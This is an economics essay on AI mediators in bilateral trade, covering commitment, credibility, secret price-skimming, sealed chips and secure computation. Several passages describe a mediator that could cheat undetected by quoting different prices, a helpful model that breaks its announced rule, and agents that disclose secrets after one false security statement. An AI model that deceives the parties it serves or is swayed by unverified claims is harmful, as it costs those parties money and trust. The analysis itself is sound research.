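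With descriptions, the guess rose by a dollar for each extra dollar in the true limit, and the average error was $48. With secret figures, it rose by only 21 cents, and the average error was $92. Deleting every personal detail from the transcripts did little to hide the limits, because the agents' questions and hesitations still fitted the kind of person they represented. However, the researchers wrote each description to suggest a price level, so real people's limits are probably harder to guess.

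A mediator can tolerate errors of this size better than a seller can. Lobel, Moreira and Mouchtaki (2025), in *Randomly Wrong Signals*, show that a seller who charges exactly what a noisy model predicts can lose much revenue, because whenever the prediction is too high, the price is too. They recommend charging somewhat less than the prediction. A mediator that proposes the midpoint of its two estimates already leaves a margin for error on each side. If each estimate is off by at most 0.1, every deal with a gap above 0.2 goes through. Those deals alone produce about 90 per cent of the full gains, compared with 84 per cent under the best rule that relies on reports.

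Lobel and colleagues also consider hallucinations, meaning predictions that look plausible but are unrelated to the buyer. Suppose the mediator knows the seller's cost exactly, but one time in ten its figure for the buyer is a random number. It still achieves 97 per cent of the full gains, because the parties can refuse a bad price and many random prices are acceptable.

### Who would agree to be read?

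These figures assume that the parties let the mediator use their data and don't distort it. Both have reason to agree to this before they learn their valuations, because each expects 1/12 (about 0.083) from a midpoint mediator that will see everything, compared with 9/128 (about 0.070) from the best rule that relies on reports. Similarly, in Dai and Merotto's model, firms that grant access in advance do as well in total as they would under a mediator that sees their types directly.

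Once a buyer knows his valuation v, he expects to gain v²/4 under the midpoint mediator and (v − 1/4)²/2 under the best rule that relies on reports (or nothing, if v is below 1/4). Most buyers still prefer to grant access, but those with valuations above about 0.85 don't, because the reporting rule has to pay them to be honest. For example, a buyer with a valuation of 0.9 expects to gain 0.2025 if the mediator reads his data and 0.211 if it has to ask him.

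But refusing access also reveals information. If only buyers above 0.85 refuse, a mediator that is free to draw conclusions will treat anyone who refuses as if they were at about 0.93. Refusers below 0.93 would then do better to grant access, which raises the average among the remaining refusers, and the process repeats until almost nobody refuses. A right to refuse therefore protects buyers only if the mediator must ignore the refusal when it sets the price.

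A party may also worry about later uses of its data. According to *Private Learning in Bilateral Trade* (2026), a trading rule trained on past valuations can leak those valuations, and the best current learning methods depend so closely on their data that outsiders can easily recover some of it. The paper develops methods with differential privacy, a guarantee that adding or removing one person's data barely changes the result.

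A party that expects the AI to read its data can also change what the AI will find. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) had language models choose between pairs of hotel rooms and used their choices to estimate how much they would pay for each feature. Adding information about the user, such as a persona or past choices, raised or lowered these amounts over a very wide range. A buyer who knew this might spend a few weeks asking his shopping assistant about discounts so that an AI mediator with access to those chats would underestimate what he would pay.

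Under the midpoint mediator, a buyer who values the good at 0.9 can save half a cent per deal by making his valuation look one cent lower. The deals he loses were worth almost nothing to him. Since he trades 90 per cent of the time, he gains 0.45 cents on average, and he will adjust his data unless doing so costs more than that. If faking is free, his data is just another report and the impossibility theorem still applies, so the mediator gains only from data that is costly to fake.

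### Checking evidence

A party can also choose to prove something. In *Mediated Disclosure*, Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026) study a sender who knows a fact and can show a mediator some evidence or none. The mediator has already announced a rule, possibly a random one, for turning what it receives into a message to the other party, who then acts. The evidence has "complete provability" if, for each fact the sender might know, there is evidence that only a sender who knows that fact could show.

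Suppose a used car is equally likely to be sound or faulty. At the asking price, the buyer gains 0.55 from a sound car and loses 1 on a faulty one, and the seller wants to sell either way. An inspection report would prove the car's condition. If the seller deals directly with the buyer, the car sells only when it is sound, which is half the time.

Now suppose a mediator receives the report in confidence. It recommends buying every sound car and 55 per cent of faulty ones, and it recommends against buying if the seller submits no report. The seller of a faulty car submits the report, because a 55 per cent chance of a sale is better than none. The buyer breaks even on average and follows the advice, so the car sells 77.5 per cent of the time, the same rate as when the mediator could see the conditions for investment directly.

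Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that this holds generally when every type of sender places the same value on each of the other party's actions. With complete provability, a mediator can then bring about every outcome that the other party would go along with, as if it saw the facts directly. Without it, there are always some preferences the other party could have that would prevent this.

The other party may not welcome this. The car buyer expected to gain 0.275 by dealing directly, but expects to gain nothing with the mediator. The theorem describes what a mediator could do with evidence, including on behalf of one side.

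Suppose next that an inspection can reveal a fault but can never rule out a hidden one. The seller of a sound car then can't prove that it is sound, and the seller of a faulty car can look the same by staying silent. The mediator must therefore give faulty cars at least as high a chance of a sale as sound ones. A recommendation to buy would then lose the buyer money on average, so no cars sell.

The opposite gap does no harm in this example. If a clean report proves that a car is sound but nothing can prove a fault, the mediator recommends every car with a clean report and 55 per cent of the others. Partial evidence is enough here because the sellers who get better treatment are the ones who can prove their cars are sound.

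Silence is harder to discourage when different types of sender want different outcomes. The mediator discourages it by responding with an outcome that every type dislikes, and such an outcome may not exist. A plaintiff with a strong case may prefer a trial to a small settlement, while a plaintiff with a weak case prefers the settlement. Suppose the mediator wants to settle the strong case and send the weak one to trial. However it responds to silence, at least one plaintiff would rather say nothing than submit evidence. Whitmeyer and Zhang show that the mediator can reach every outcome the other party would accept only if provability is complete and no two types rank any pair of outcomes in strictly opposite ways.

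Their model has only one informed party, so it doesn't settle what evidence can do when both sides have secrets, but it suggests which evidence to look for. A buyer wants a low price, so he needs to prove that his limit is low. A rival seller's offer of an identical car at 0.6 proves this, because he would never pay this seller more than 0.6. A seller can likewise use a rival bid to prove that her limit is high. But no document proves that a buyer doesn't much like a car. The mediator also has to confirm a rival offer with whoever made it, because documents are easy to fake.

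### Telling a party what the deal is worth

In some disputes the parties don't know their own valuations. Gottardi and Mezzetti mention the settlement talks between Bayer and more than 13,000 plaintiffs who said the weed killer Roundup had caused their cancer. The claims raised new legal questions, and an experienced mediator could help each side judge how a trial might turn out. An AI system that had studied many similar cases might do the same. Gottardi and Mezzetti's mediator controls how quickly each party learns its valuation but never sees what the party concludes.

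In the main example, the valuations are again uniform between 0 and 1, but neither party knows its own at the start. The mediator fixes a price of 0.5. As time t runs from 0 to 0.5, each party privately learns whether its valuation is exactly t, exactly 1 − t, or somewhere in between, so the parties rule out the most extreme valuations first. Either party can stop the process at any time and decide whether the sale takes place, and the other has to comply.

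| Buyer's valuation | Seller's cost | Who stops, and when | Decision | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.4 | Buyer, at t = 0.1 | Buy | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | Buyer, at t = 0.1 | Buy | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | Seller, at t = 0.2 | Sell | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | Seller, at t = 0.2 | Keep | 0 | 0 |

If each party stops as soon as it learns its valuation, the sale takes place exactly when the buyer values the object more. The party that stops is at one end of the remaining range and the other is somewhere inside it, so the party that stops knows whose valuation is higher. It also wants the object to end up with whoever values it more. A buyer who learns that he is at the top wants to buy at 0.5, and a seller who learns that she is at the top wants to keep the object.

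Neither party gains by stopping sooner. A buyer who hasn't yet learned his valuation expects it to be 0.5 on average, so buying at 0.5 gains him nothing. If he waits, there is an even chance that his valuation is the higher one. It then averages (2 − t)/3, which is more than 0.5 until the very end. So at the start, waiting is worth (2/3 − 1/2)/2 = 1/12 to him. The seller also expects to gain 1/12, and together they get the full 1/6.

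A fixed price normally loses the deals in the second and third rows because one party would refuse. Here that party agrees because it doesn't yet know enough to object. When the 0.9 buyer stops, the seller whose cost is 0.7 knows only that it is between 0.1 and 0.9, so she expects to break even. Some people will find it troubling that a mediator would arrange this, even though both parties gain on average and could agree to the procedure in advance.

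The gradual process matters because, if both parties learn something only once and at the same time, no trading rule produces every worthwhile deal and no others. With a price fixed in advance, the best plan is to tell the buyer only whether his valuation is above 1/3 and the seller only whether her cost is below 2/3. They trade if both answers are yes, for a gain of 4/27, or 89 per cent of the full gains. This is more than fully informed parties can achieve under any rule without a subsidy, but it includes some deals in which the seller values the object more than the buyer does.

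A single round can be efficient if the parties learn one after the other. The seller learns her cost s and reports it, and the buyer learns only whether his valuation is above her report. The price is (1 + s′)/2, the average valuation of buyers above a report of s′. A seller who reports s′ expects

(1 − s′) × ((1 + s′)/2 − s),

which is largest at s′ = s, so she is honest. With a cost of 0.4, she sells at 0.7 to a buyer who knows only that his valuation is above 0.4. He expects to break even, and she gets all the expected gains. If he had the slightest private hint that his valuation was below average for that group, he would refuse.

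Gradual learning can still work when the parties start with small hints like this. In the uniform example, any fixed price from 1/3 to 2/3 works if the mediator adjusts the pace of learning to match, and this range leaves room for some initial private information. The result also extends to correlated valuations, which are common in lawsuits, without side bets. But if the parties already know a lot about their own valuations, no single price keeps every type waiting, and when they know everything, the impossibility theorem applies again.

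The parties also have to carry out the decision, which may look bad to them by then. In the symmetric example, a party that has to comply expects to break even, but with unequal distributions it may expect a loss. Gottardi and Mezzetti offer a version in which the object changes hands repeatedly at the fixed price while the parties learn in small steps. Either party can stop the process, and the object then stays with whoever holds it, so nobody has to make a last trade against their interest. The smaller the steps, the closer the outcome is to efficiency.

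The mediator's control over learning is the hardest condition to meet. The mediator must either have information that the parties can't get elsewhere or keep them from looking for it. A plaintiff who can ask another AI system what her claim is worth may know most of the answer before mediation begins, or find it out halfway through. Gradual learning therefore suits disputes in which the mediator has records that outside models don't have, such as confidential settlements from earlier cases.

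## Can the mediator be held to its own rules?

So far we have assumed that the mediator follows the rule it announced. In the uniform example, the best rule is hard to follow because it requires the mediator to refuse deals it knows are good if their gap is less than 1/4.

Suppose the mediator still applies the best rule when the gap is at least 1/4, but proposes the midpoint instead of refusing when the gap is smaller. A buyer with a valuation of 0.9 who faces an honest seller now expects a gain of 0.227 if he tells the truth. He does best, however, by reporting 0.65, exactly 1/4 below his valuation, which raises his expected gain to 0.258. The deals he used to lose by reporting that value now go through. Every buyer with a valuation above 1/2 underreports by the same amount, so proposing the midpoint brings back the lying that the mediator's refusals prevented.

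Peacemakers face the same problem. In *Which Side Are You On?*, Kydd (2003) objects that the mediator in mechanism design is "really an automaton". To keep both sides honest, this mediator must let some conflicts happen even after it has learned enough to prevent them. Kydd does not believe a mediator that wants peace would do this.

### Choosing to learn less

Eilat and Pauzner (2021), in *Bilateral trade with a benevolent intermediary*, worked out what a mediator can achieve if it cares only about the two sides' joint gains and can't promise to act against that aim. The mediator first chooses which messages each side may send. The buyer and seller then each send a message, at the same time, or opt out. Finally, the mediator decides whether the sale goes ahead and at what price. The parties must accept its decision, but it decides only after reading the messages, m, so it does whatever looks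 best at that point:

- if E[b − s | m] > 0, the sale goes ahead;
- if E[b − s | m] < 0, it doesn't;
- if E[b − s | m] = 0, the mediator can do either.

Eilat and Pauzner call this the credibility constraint. It rules out exact reports, because a mediator that knew both valuations would approve every worthwhile deal. Without a subsidy, no mediator can do that and still get both sides to report honestly.

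The mediator can avoid this by asking less precise questions. In the uniform example, it can ask each side just whether its valuation is above or below 1/2. The table shows what a sale would then be worth on average.

| | Seller below 1/2 | Seller above 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer above 1/2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Buyer below 1/2 | 0 | −0.5 |

The mediator approves the sale when the buyer is above 1/2 and the seller below, and sets a price of 1/2. It refuses when the average gain is negative. It can also refuse when the average gain is zero, because refusing doesn't reduce the expected gain given its information. Some buyers and sellers in the zero-average case, such as a seller at 0.55 and a buyer at 0.7, would gain from trading, but the mediator can't identify them.

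Both sides answer honestly, and the outcome is the same as with a posted price of 1/2. The expected gains are 1/8, or 89 per cent of the 9/64 that a mediator with full commitment could achieve.

A finer question would make things worse. If the mediator asked whether each valuation was in the bottom, middle or top third, it would approve a sale whenever the buyer's answer was higher than the seller's, because each such sale is worth at least 1/3 on average. With honest answers, the expected gains would be 4/27 (about 0.148). That is more than 9/64 (about 0.141), the most any procedure can achieve without outside money, so honest answers would require a subsidy averaging 1/27. Eilat and Pauzner prove that with uniform valuations, no set of questions does better than the best posted price.

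With other distributions the mediator can sometimes do better. In a simplified version of one of Eilat and Pauzner's examples, the seller's cost is either 0.05 or 0.55 and the buyer's valuation is either 0.45 or 0.95, all equally likely. The best posted price loses one of the three worthwhile deals and yields an average gain of 0.325. A mediator can close all three, at prices of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, for an average gain of 0.425. Its lack of commitment does no harm here because it never has to refuse a worthwhile deal. However, Eilat and Pauzner find that the mediator always uses only a finite number of possible messages, and that under standard conditions on the distributions it does strictly worse than the best rule.

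An outside subsidy raises expected gains more when the mediator cannot commit to its rules, because the money lets it ask finer questions. In the uniform example, a subsidy of 1/27 raises expected gains by 62 per cent of the money spent, compared with 36 per cent for a mediator that can commit.

Even the vague mediator must commit to not asking a second question. If both sides say they are below 1/2, a natural next step is to try a price of 1/4. But a buyer with a valuation of 0.6 who expects this will claim to be below 1/2, because his expected gain from the second round is 0.0875, compared with 0.05 from answering truthfully and buying at 1/2. Every buyer with a valuation between 1/2 and 3/4 has the same incentive.

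### Fixed programs and helpful models

Eilat and Pauzner mention a "hard-wired machine" as one way to get commitment. Whether an AI mediator is such a machine depends on how it reaches its decisions. If ordinary code compares the two reports and applies the 1/4 rule, nobody can persuade it to reverse a refusal. A language model trained to be helpful, which reads both sides' limits and looks for the best outcome in each case, is much closer to the benevolent intermediary. Given a seller at 0.5 and a buyer at 0.7, it will tend to propose 0.6, and making the model cleverer or kinder doesn't remove that tendency.

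One solution is to keep the parties' reports from the mediator. Eilat and Pauzner show that in the uniform example, a mediator without commitment can achieve the full 9/64 if a fixed device receives the reports and passes on only "trade at this price" or "no trade". Some of the pairs the device rejects would be good deals, but on average the seller in these pairs values the object about 0.2 more than the buyer does. A mediator that knows only that the result was "no trade" therefore has no reason to force a sale. An AI product could work the same way, with a short program that holds the two figures and a language model that explains the result without access to them. That language model would have to be separate from any model that interviewed the parties.

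This still requires the mediator to stop after announcing "no trade". If it then suggested that the parties try a price of 1/2, a seller with a value of 0.4 and a buyer with a value of 0.6 would both accept, and other buyers would start to understate their values. Eilat and Pauzner also warn that, with other distributions of values, such a device can't always achieve the same gains as the best rule. Many operators may find it simpler to post a price.

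### When the parties keep talking

After a mediator refuses a deal, the parties can still make their own. Under the best rule, a seller whose cost is 0.4 and who hears that there is no deal infers that the buyer's valuation is below 0.65. If she can then make him one final offer, her best price is 0.525. By the same reasoning, any seller with a cost of up to 0.75 asks for 1/8 more than her cost.

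The buyer would like to receive such an offer from every seller. If his valuation is 0.9 and he reports it honestly, he expects to gain about 0.22, including the occasional side deal. If he reports 0.25 or less, the mediator finds no deal for him with anyone, the sellers come to him directly, and he expects to gain about 0.30. Sellers would eventually notice that "no deal" no longer meant a low valuation and raise their prices, but that would not make the buyer's reports honest again. The side deals also could not raise the total gains above 9/64, because mediation followed by haggling is itself a bargaining procedure, subject to the same limit.

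The parties could promise each other not to deal after a refusal, but they can release each other from that promise and will want to whenever they find a good deal. To make the promise hold, someone else must stand to lose if they break it. *Commitment via Third-Party Contracts in Bilateral Trade* (Basford, Condorelli and Kasyap, 2026) studies a seller who signs a public contract with a third party before she learns her cost. The buyer then names a price, and the contract determines what the seller pays or receives if she accepts.

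Their formulas give a simple contract for the uniform example. The seller pays the third party a fee of 1/6 in advance, and the third party matches whatever the buyer pays her. A buyer with valuation v offers v/2, so the seller receives v in total. She accepts whenever her cost is below v, so every worthwhile deal goes through. On average, the seller and the third party break even and the buyer gets the whole gain.

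Suppose the buyer offers 0.3 and the seller's cost is 0.4. A sale would earn her 0.2, including the matching payment, but it would cost the third party 0.3. The third party could pay her 0.25 to refuse, and both would be better off. If the buyer expects them to renegotiate like this, the contract has no effect on his offer. The seller accepts only offers above her cost, and the expected gains fall from 1/6 to 1/8. Basford and colleagues conclude that a secret contract has no effect on the offer either, because a buyer who can't see the terms must assume that the seller will accept any offer above her cost.

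### Mediators with interests of their own

A mediator may also care about something other than the parties' joint gains. Yamaguchi's agent, for example, earns a commission and proposes a price after a separate device has recommended one. Suppose a seller values an object at $25 or $80 and a buyer values it at $60 or $100, with all combinations equally likely. The table applies Yamaguchi's results to this case and counts any commission as part of the gains.

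| Who names the price | $25 seller, $60 buyer | $25 seller, $100 buyer | $80 seller, $100 buyer | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The seller | Never trade | Always trade | Always trade | $23.75 |
| Agent charging each side 5% | Always trade | Always trade | Trade 81% of the time | $31.55 |
| Agent charging each side 6% | Never trade | Always trade | Always trade | $23.75 |
| Unbiased mediator, no commission | Always trade | Always trade | Always trade | $32.50 |

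On her own, the $25 seller asks for $100 and loses the $60 buyer. With a 5 per cent agent, the device recommends a low price whenever the seller reports $25. It also recommends the low price to 19 per cent of pairs with an $80 seller and a $100 buyer, and those deals fail because the seller refuses. These failures discourage a $25 seller from reporting $80.

The agent follows a low recommendation because it usually means a $25 seller, who will accept. Here too, a good deal can be sacrificed because the agent doesn't know which seller it faces. But the arrangement is fragile. At 6 per cent, the device would have to spoil more of the deals with $80 sellers to keep the $25 sellers honest. A low recommendation would then be a weaker sign of a $25 seller, and the agent would do better to propose the high price every time.

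Yamaguchi finds that an unbiased mediator always does better than a biased one. Kydd reaches nearly the opposite conclusion for a mediator that tells one side how determined the other is. In his model, one country holds a share of a disputed territory and can offer some of that share to a second country, which accepts or goes to war. The first country doesn't know how bad the second would find a war. The mediator has some independent information about this, and nobody can check what it says.

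In the example Kydd uses for his figures, the first country holds 0.6 of the territory. If it fights, it can expect 0.4, less a cost of 0.3. The second country can expect 0.6, less a cost that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.4. The mediator's information about whether that cost is above or below 0.2 is right 60 per cent of the time. If the mediator learns that the cost is probably high, says so and is believed, the first country offers 0.50, and the chance of war is 20 per cent. If the mediator has the same information but says the second country is ready to fight, the offer rises to 0.58 and the chance of war falls to about 3 per cent.

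A mediator that cares only about peace will therefore always say that the other side is ready to fight, and the first country will ignore it. To be believed, the mediator must also want the first country to keep its territory. If the mediator also loses 0.3 from war, it must care about the first country's share between about 0.8 and 1.4 times as much as that country does. With these figures, a credible mediator lets the first country make better-informed offers, but the average chance of war is 12.5 per cent with or without one.

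Kydd's historical examples are the Falklands and Kosovo. In 1982 the American Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, who sympathized with Britain, had an envoy warn Argentina's President Galtieri that the British would fight, and Galtieri didn't believe it. In 1999 Serbia's leader, Slobodan Milosevic, accepted NATO's terms after Russia, which was friendly to Serbia, warned him to take the threat of a ground attack seriously. Two cases can't rule out other explanations, and Kydd cites Stigler's counterargument that Russia no longer sided with Milosevic and that the threat of invasion was unimportant.

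The two conclusions differ because the mediators do different jobs. Nobody has to believe Yamaguchi's agent, since a buyer can compare any price with his own valuation. Kydd's mediator can only make claims about the other side, so its credibility depends on whether it has a reason to lie. The mediators' preferences don't explain the difference, because Yamaguchi reports similar results for an agent that, like Kydd's mediator, favours one side and also loses if talks fail.

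Bias doesn't always make a mediator believable. *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (Kydd, 2006) considers a mediator that tries to persuade two parties to trust each other. In a single round of dealings, the mediator fails if it is biased towards one side or cares only about cooperation. To succeed, it has to care about the issue itself and favour a moderate outcome.

An AI mediator trained or paid to produce agreements would have the same credibility problem as the peace-loving mediator if it told a buyer, "She won't go any lower." It would have a reason to say this whether or not it was true. It can avoid the problem by proposing terms without saying how firm the other side is.

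### Cheating that neither side can see

A mediator may also break its rules for money if it can avoid being caught. *Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) calls an auction credible if the auctioneer does best by following the rules even when she could break them undetected. Her cheating goes undetected if everything each bidder sees has an innocent explanation, meaning that an honest auctioneer could have shown him the same thing if the other bids had been different. In a second-price auction, for example, a bidder who offers $100 and is charged $99 can't tell whether anyone really bid $99. Akbarpour and Li quote a Connecticut auctioneer who charged a trusting elderly customer his full bid on every lot.

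Their trilemma concerns auctions that maximize the seller's revenue and charge only the winner, when bidders' valuations are independent and come from the same distribution. Such an auction can have any two of these properties, but not all three: it takes sealed bids in a single round, bidding honestly is a dominant strategy, and it is credible.

| Auction | Single round of sealed bids | Honesty is a dominant strategy | Credible |
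|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ascending | No | Yes | Yes |

The first-price auction is credible because the winner pays his own bid, which the auctioneer can't misrepresent to him. In an ascending auction she can invent rival bids, but each one may drive away a real bidder, and that risk isn't worth taking if she has set the best reserve price.

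A price that depends on someone else's secret report is also dangerous in a sale between two people. Akbarpour and Li describe a middleman who quotes the buyer more than the seller asked and keeps the difference. A mediator can do the same under the best rule for the uniform example. If the seller reports 0.4 and the buyer 0.9, they should trade at 0.6. The mediator could instead charge the buyer 0.683, as if the seller had reported 0.65, and pay the seller 0.517, as if the buyer had reported 0.65. The mediator keeps the difference of 1/6, and each side sees a price that the rule could have produced honestly.

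The parties can prevent this by signing one contract with one price on it. But a mediator that favours one side could still set that price anywhere from about 0.52 to 0.63, and neither party could tell.

A single price makes it harder for a well-meaning mediator to approve deals it should refuse. Under the best rule, a buyer who reported 0.7 never pays more than 0.55, and a seller who reported 0.5 never receives less than 0.583. No single price fits both, so if the mediator closes this deal, at least one of them can tell that it broke the rule. The same is true of every pair of reports that the rule excludes. Both parties will be glad of the deal, so neither is likely to complain. But a platform with many users still has a reason to refuse, because future buyers and sellers will shade their reports if they learn that it approves such deals. That reason doesn't apply in Eilat and Pauzner's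 model, which ignores whether anyone can detect a broken promise.

The first-price solution doesn't carry over so well. The profit-maximizing broker is supposed to close a sale only if the buyer's valuation exceeds the seller's by at least 1/2. Suppose the broker charges the buyer b/2 + 1/4 and pays the seller s/2 + 1/4, so that neither payment depends on the other side's report. Both parties still do best by reporting honestly, as long as the broker follows the rule. But if the seller reports 0.4 and the buyer 0.6, the broker can break the rule by closing the sale, collect 0.55, pay out 0.45 and keep 0.1, and neither party will know.

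Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang (2025), in *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions*, found a similar problem in auctions. When the seller has private information about her own cost, even the optimal first-price auction stops being credible. After hearing from the other bidders, she can gain by quoting the last bidder a slightly lower reserve price, as if her cost were lower, and he can't tell that she has broken the rules. An ascending auction still works, but it relies on competition between buyers, and a sale between two people has only one buyer.

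A posted price avoids the trilemma if the mediator announces it to both sides at once and they trade with each other at that price. Each side answers yes or no once, answering honestly is a dominant strategy, and the mediator has no secret figure to misreport. This is consistent with the trilemma, which applies only to auctions that earn the seller as much as possible.

With any other rule, the parties could try to catch a dishonest mediator by comparing notes. Akbarpour and Li show that an auctioneer has fewer ways to cheat when bidders can share what they saw. A buyer and a seller can easily compare the prices they were quoted. But to check that the mediator calculated the price correctly, they would also have to compare their reports, which they went to a mediator to keep from each other.

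## How can two adversaries check a mediator they do not control?

Mediation theory usually assumes that the mediator will follow its rule. In *The Value of Mediation in Long Cheap Talk* (2023), for example, the mediator has no incentives, so it can't gain by breaking the rule. But the company that runs an AI mediator does have incentives, so the parties can try to isolate the mediator from that company, split it among several companies, demand proof of its results, or do without it.

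### A mediator sealed inside a chip

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor. It keeps a program and its data encrypted in memory, so that even the machine's owner can't read or alter them. Remote attestation lets outsiders find out which program is inside. The chip computes a fingerprint of the program, which changes if anyone edits a single character, and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, describes services that hold back passwords and decryption keys until the fingerprint matches an approved program. A buyer's phone could likewise wait for a match before sending his valuation.

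Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI*, apply this to the sale of an invention. (The name combines AI with NDA, for non-disclosure agreement.) An investor won't pay for an idea he hasn't seen, but once he has seen it he can use it without paying. The inventor therefore shows him nothing. The proposal gets around this in five steps:

1. The inventor and the investor each decide whether to send an AI agent into a sealed environment. If either refuses, the inventor discloses nothing.
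2. The investor gives his agent a maximum budget, and the inventor gives hers the details of the invention.
3. Inside, the inventor's agent shows the invention to the investor's agent, and the two bargain over a price.
4. The investor's agent offers a payment or leaves. The inventor's agent checks the offer and accepts it or leaves.
5. If both accept, the program releases the invention to the investor and the payment to the inventor. If either leaves, or time runs out, the program deletes everything.

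Suppose the invention is worth $1 million with the investor's backing and $200,000 to the inventor alone. The agents split the extra $800,000 equally, so the price is $600,000 and each side is $400,000 better off than without a deal. A human investor who turned the idea down would still remember it, but the program can erase its copy.

The sealed program receives both sides' secrets, as a mediator does, but an invention is an unusual secret because the investor's agent can inspect it and see what it is worth. Nobody can inspect how much a buyer wants a car. The model also assumes that both agents know what the invention is worth to the inventor alone. Sealing the environment prevents theft, but if she alone knew that value, it would not stop her from overstating it to raise the price by 50 cents for each extra dollar she claimed.

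The investor can also bargain by limiting his agent's budget. If he gives the agent only $300,000, the inventor does better to accept that than to keep an idea worth $200,000 to her. Stephenson and colleagues suggest that she could respond by disclosing less of the invention, or that the parties could inspect the budget first.

*Facilitating Agreements without Information Disclosure* (Bires, 2025) describes a similar arrangement, in which each party's language model negotiates with full information but reports back only a limited part of it.

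### How large a secret the chips can protect

Sealed chips have flaws, and attackers sometimes get in. Stephenson and colleagues therefore propose splitting the secret among chips from several providers, so that any k of them can reconstruct it but fewer can't. The remaining danger is that k providers collude. If nobody catches them, each gets a share ω/k of a secret worth ω. If someone does, each pays a penalty C. Let p_k be the chance that a group of k is caught. Colluding doesn't pay if

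(1 − p_k) × ω/k ≤ p_k × C, which means ω ≤ k × C × p_k / (1 − p_k).

The chance of detecting a conspiracy of k breaches is p_k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^γ), where p is the chance of detecting a single breach. If γ is above 1, the conspiracy is easier to detect than k separate breaches.

The paper's example has five providers, any three of which can reconstruct the secret, with p at 0.5 per cent and γ at 2. Three conspirators have a 4.4 per cent chance of being caught. The penalty is $7.5 billion, assuming that a provider caught cheating loses its whole confidential-computing business. These figures put the limit at about $1 billion, but they are guesses, which the paper calls "somewhat ad hoc", and the result is sensitive to them. If γ is 1, the limit falls to about $340 million. With a single provider, it is about $38 million.

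Even the lowest figure is far above the value of an ordinary used car, but the limit applies to everything that one breach would expose. A platform that stores the reports from 100,000 car sales, with $1,000 at stake in each, is protecting $100 million. The calculation also applies only to providers with a business to lose, which an outside hacker may not have.

Agents can make mistakes inside the environment too. Suppose inventions are worth anything from zero to $1 million, with all values equally likely, and the right price is 60 per cent of the value. The investor's agent aims for that price but misses by a random amount in either direction. The inventor's agent rejects every underpayment, so half the deals fail, and in the other half the investor overpays. Without a budget cap, the investor expects to lose money once the errors can exceed $400,000. A cap of $600,000, the right price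 for the most valuable invention, raises that threshold to $600,000.

Stephenson and colleagues conclude that the arrangement is robust to imperfect agents, meaning that both sides still expect to do better than with no deal. But half the worthwhile deals fail however small the errors are, because the agent aims exactly at the lowest price the other side will accept. The cap also doesn't stop the investor's agent from paying several hundred thousand dollars for a worthless idea.

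### Do agents respond to evidence of security?

A language model works the same way on an ordinary server as in a sealed environment, so only the text it receives can indicate where it is running. Bottazzi and Park became interested in this limitation after a trial with the board game Diplomacy (*Security awareness in LLM agents*, 2026). They had expected sealed negotiations to help language-model players form alliances, but the players formed fewer and weaker ones.

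Bottazzi and Park had ten models each play an inventor's agent answering an investor's question about an invention. They used ten inventions and four kinds of evidence about security, and ran every combination five times, for 2,000 replies. Another model scored each reply from 0 (nothing disclosed) to 1 (everything disclosed).

| Evidence in the agent's instructions | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
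| A statement that the environment is not sealed | 0.303 |
| A statement that it is sealed | 0.445 |
| The same statement, and an attestation that passes | 0.468 |
| The same statement, and an attestation that fails | 0.091 |

All ten models disclosed less after a failed attestation than after the bare statement. After a successful one, seven disclosed more and three disclosed less. Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 0.57 to 0.16. Bottazzi and Park conclude that models reliably notice signs of danger but can't reliably verify safety.

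None of the agents was really in a sealed environment, though, and the attestation was just a tool that returned "true" or "false". The agents could not check it, so those that ignored a passing result may have had good reason. One untrue sentence raised disclosure by nearly half, which is more worrying for anyone who plans to rely on such agents.

Ordinary software on each party's own device can check the chip's signature before it sends anything, so the parties to a mediation don't have to depend on a language model's judgement to do this. Delegates have a harder problem, because they already hold the secret and have to decide how much of it to tell the other side's agent.

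### Splitting the mediator in two

Secure multi-party computation lets several computers compute a result from private figures that none of them can see. Suppose a buyer would pay $9,000 for a car and the seller would accept $6,000. Everyone agrees to keep only the remainder after dividing by 100,000, so 109,000 counts as 9,000. The buyer sends one mediator a random number, say 73,412, and sends a second mediator 35,588, which brings the total to 109,000. Either number alone is random and carries no information about his limit. The seller splits her 6,000 into 20,155 and 85,845 in the same way.

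The first mediator adds its two numbers and gets 93,567. The second gets 121,433, or 21,433 after dropping the 100,000. These results add up to 115,000, or 15,000 after dropping 100,000 again, and half of that is the midpoint price of $7,500. Neither mediator has seen either limit. Addition is easy in this system, but to compare two hidden figures, for example to check that a deal is possible, the mediators have to exchange many more disguised numbers.

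Sakuma, Okuhara and Kawachi (2025), in *Scalability Evaluation of Secure Computations for Multi-Issue Negotiation*, built a negotiation system this way. The parties must agree on items for a package of limited size, and each party gives every item a private score. One mediator proposes changes to the package. Two other mediators hold the split scores and work out, without seeing them, whether a change would raise the parties' total. An earlier system by Katsuhide Fujita, Takayuki Ito and Mark Klein also hid the scores, but it revealed every package considered, which could have let an observer guess what each party wanted. The 2025 system reveals only the final package and its total score.

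Keeping the intermediate packages secret takes much more time and data. With 17 parties and 100 rounds of changes, the new system took nearly three hours on a laptop and moved 2.3 terabytes of data, compared with 11 minutes and 71 gigabytes when it revealed them. With two parties, the main steps took about a minute.

The system assumes that all three mediators are "semi-honest", meaning that they follow the procedure but may try to learn what they can from it. It also forbids the two that hold the scores from communicating. If those two communicate anyway, they can reconstruct every score, and the parties cannot detect this. With only two parties, each can also learn the other's score for the package by subtracting its own from the published total.

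The secrecy also lets a party lie about its scores without being detected. The system looks for the package with the highest total of reported scores, so a party that doubles all its scores gets more of what it wants.

### Replacing the mediator with a conversation

A buyer and seller could avoid the risk of collusion by acting as the two computers themselves, since each has a strong reason to keep its half of the numbers from the other. In 1982 Andrew Yao showed that two parties can compute a joint result this way, under standard cryptographic assumptions. Game theorists asked a related question about when people who only talk to one another can achieve everything that a trusted mediator could.

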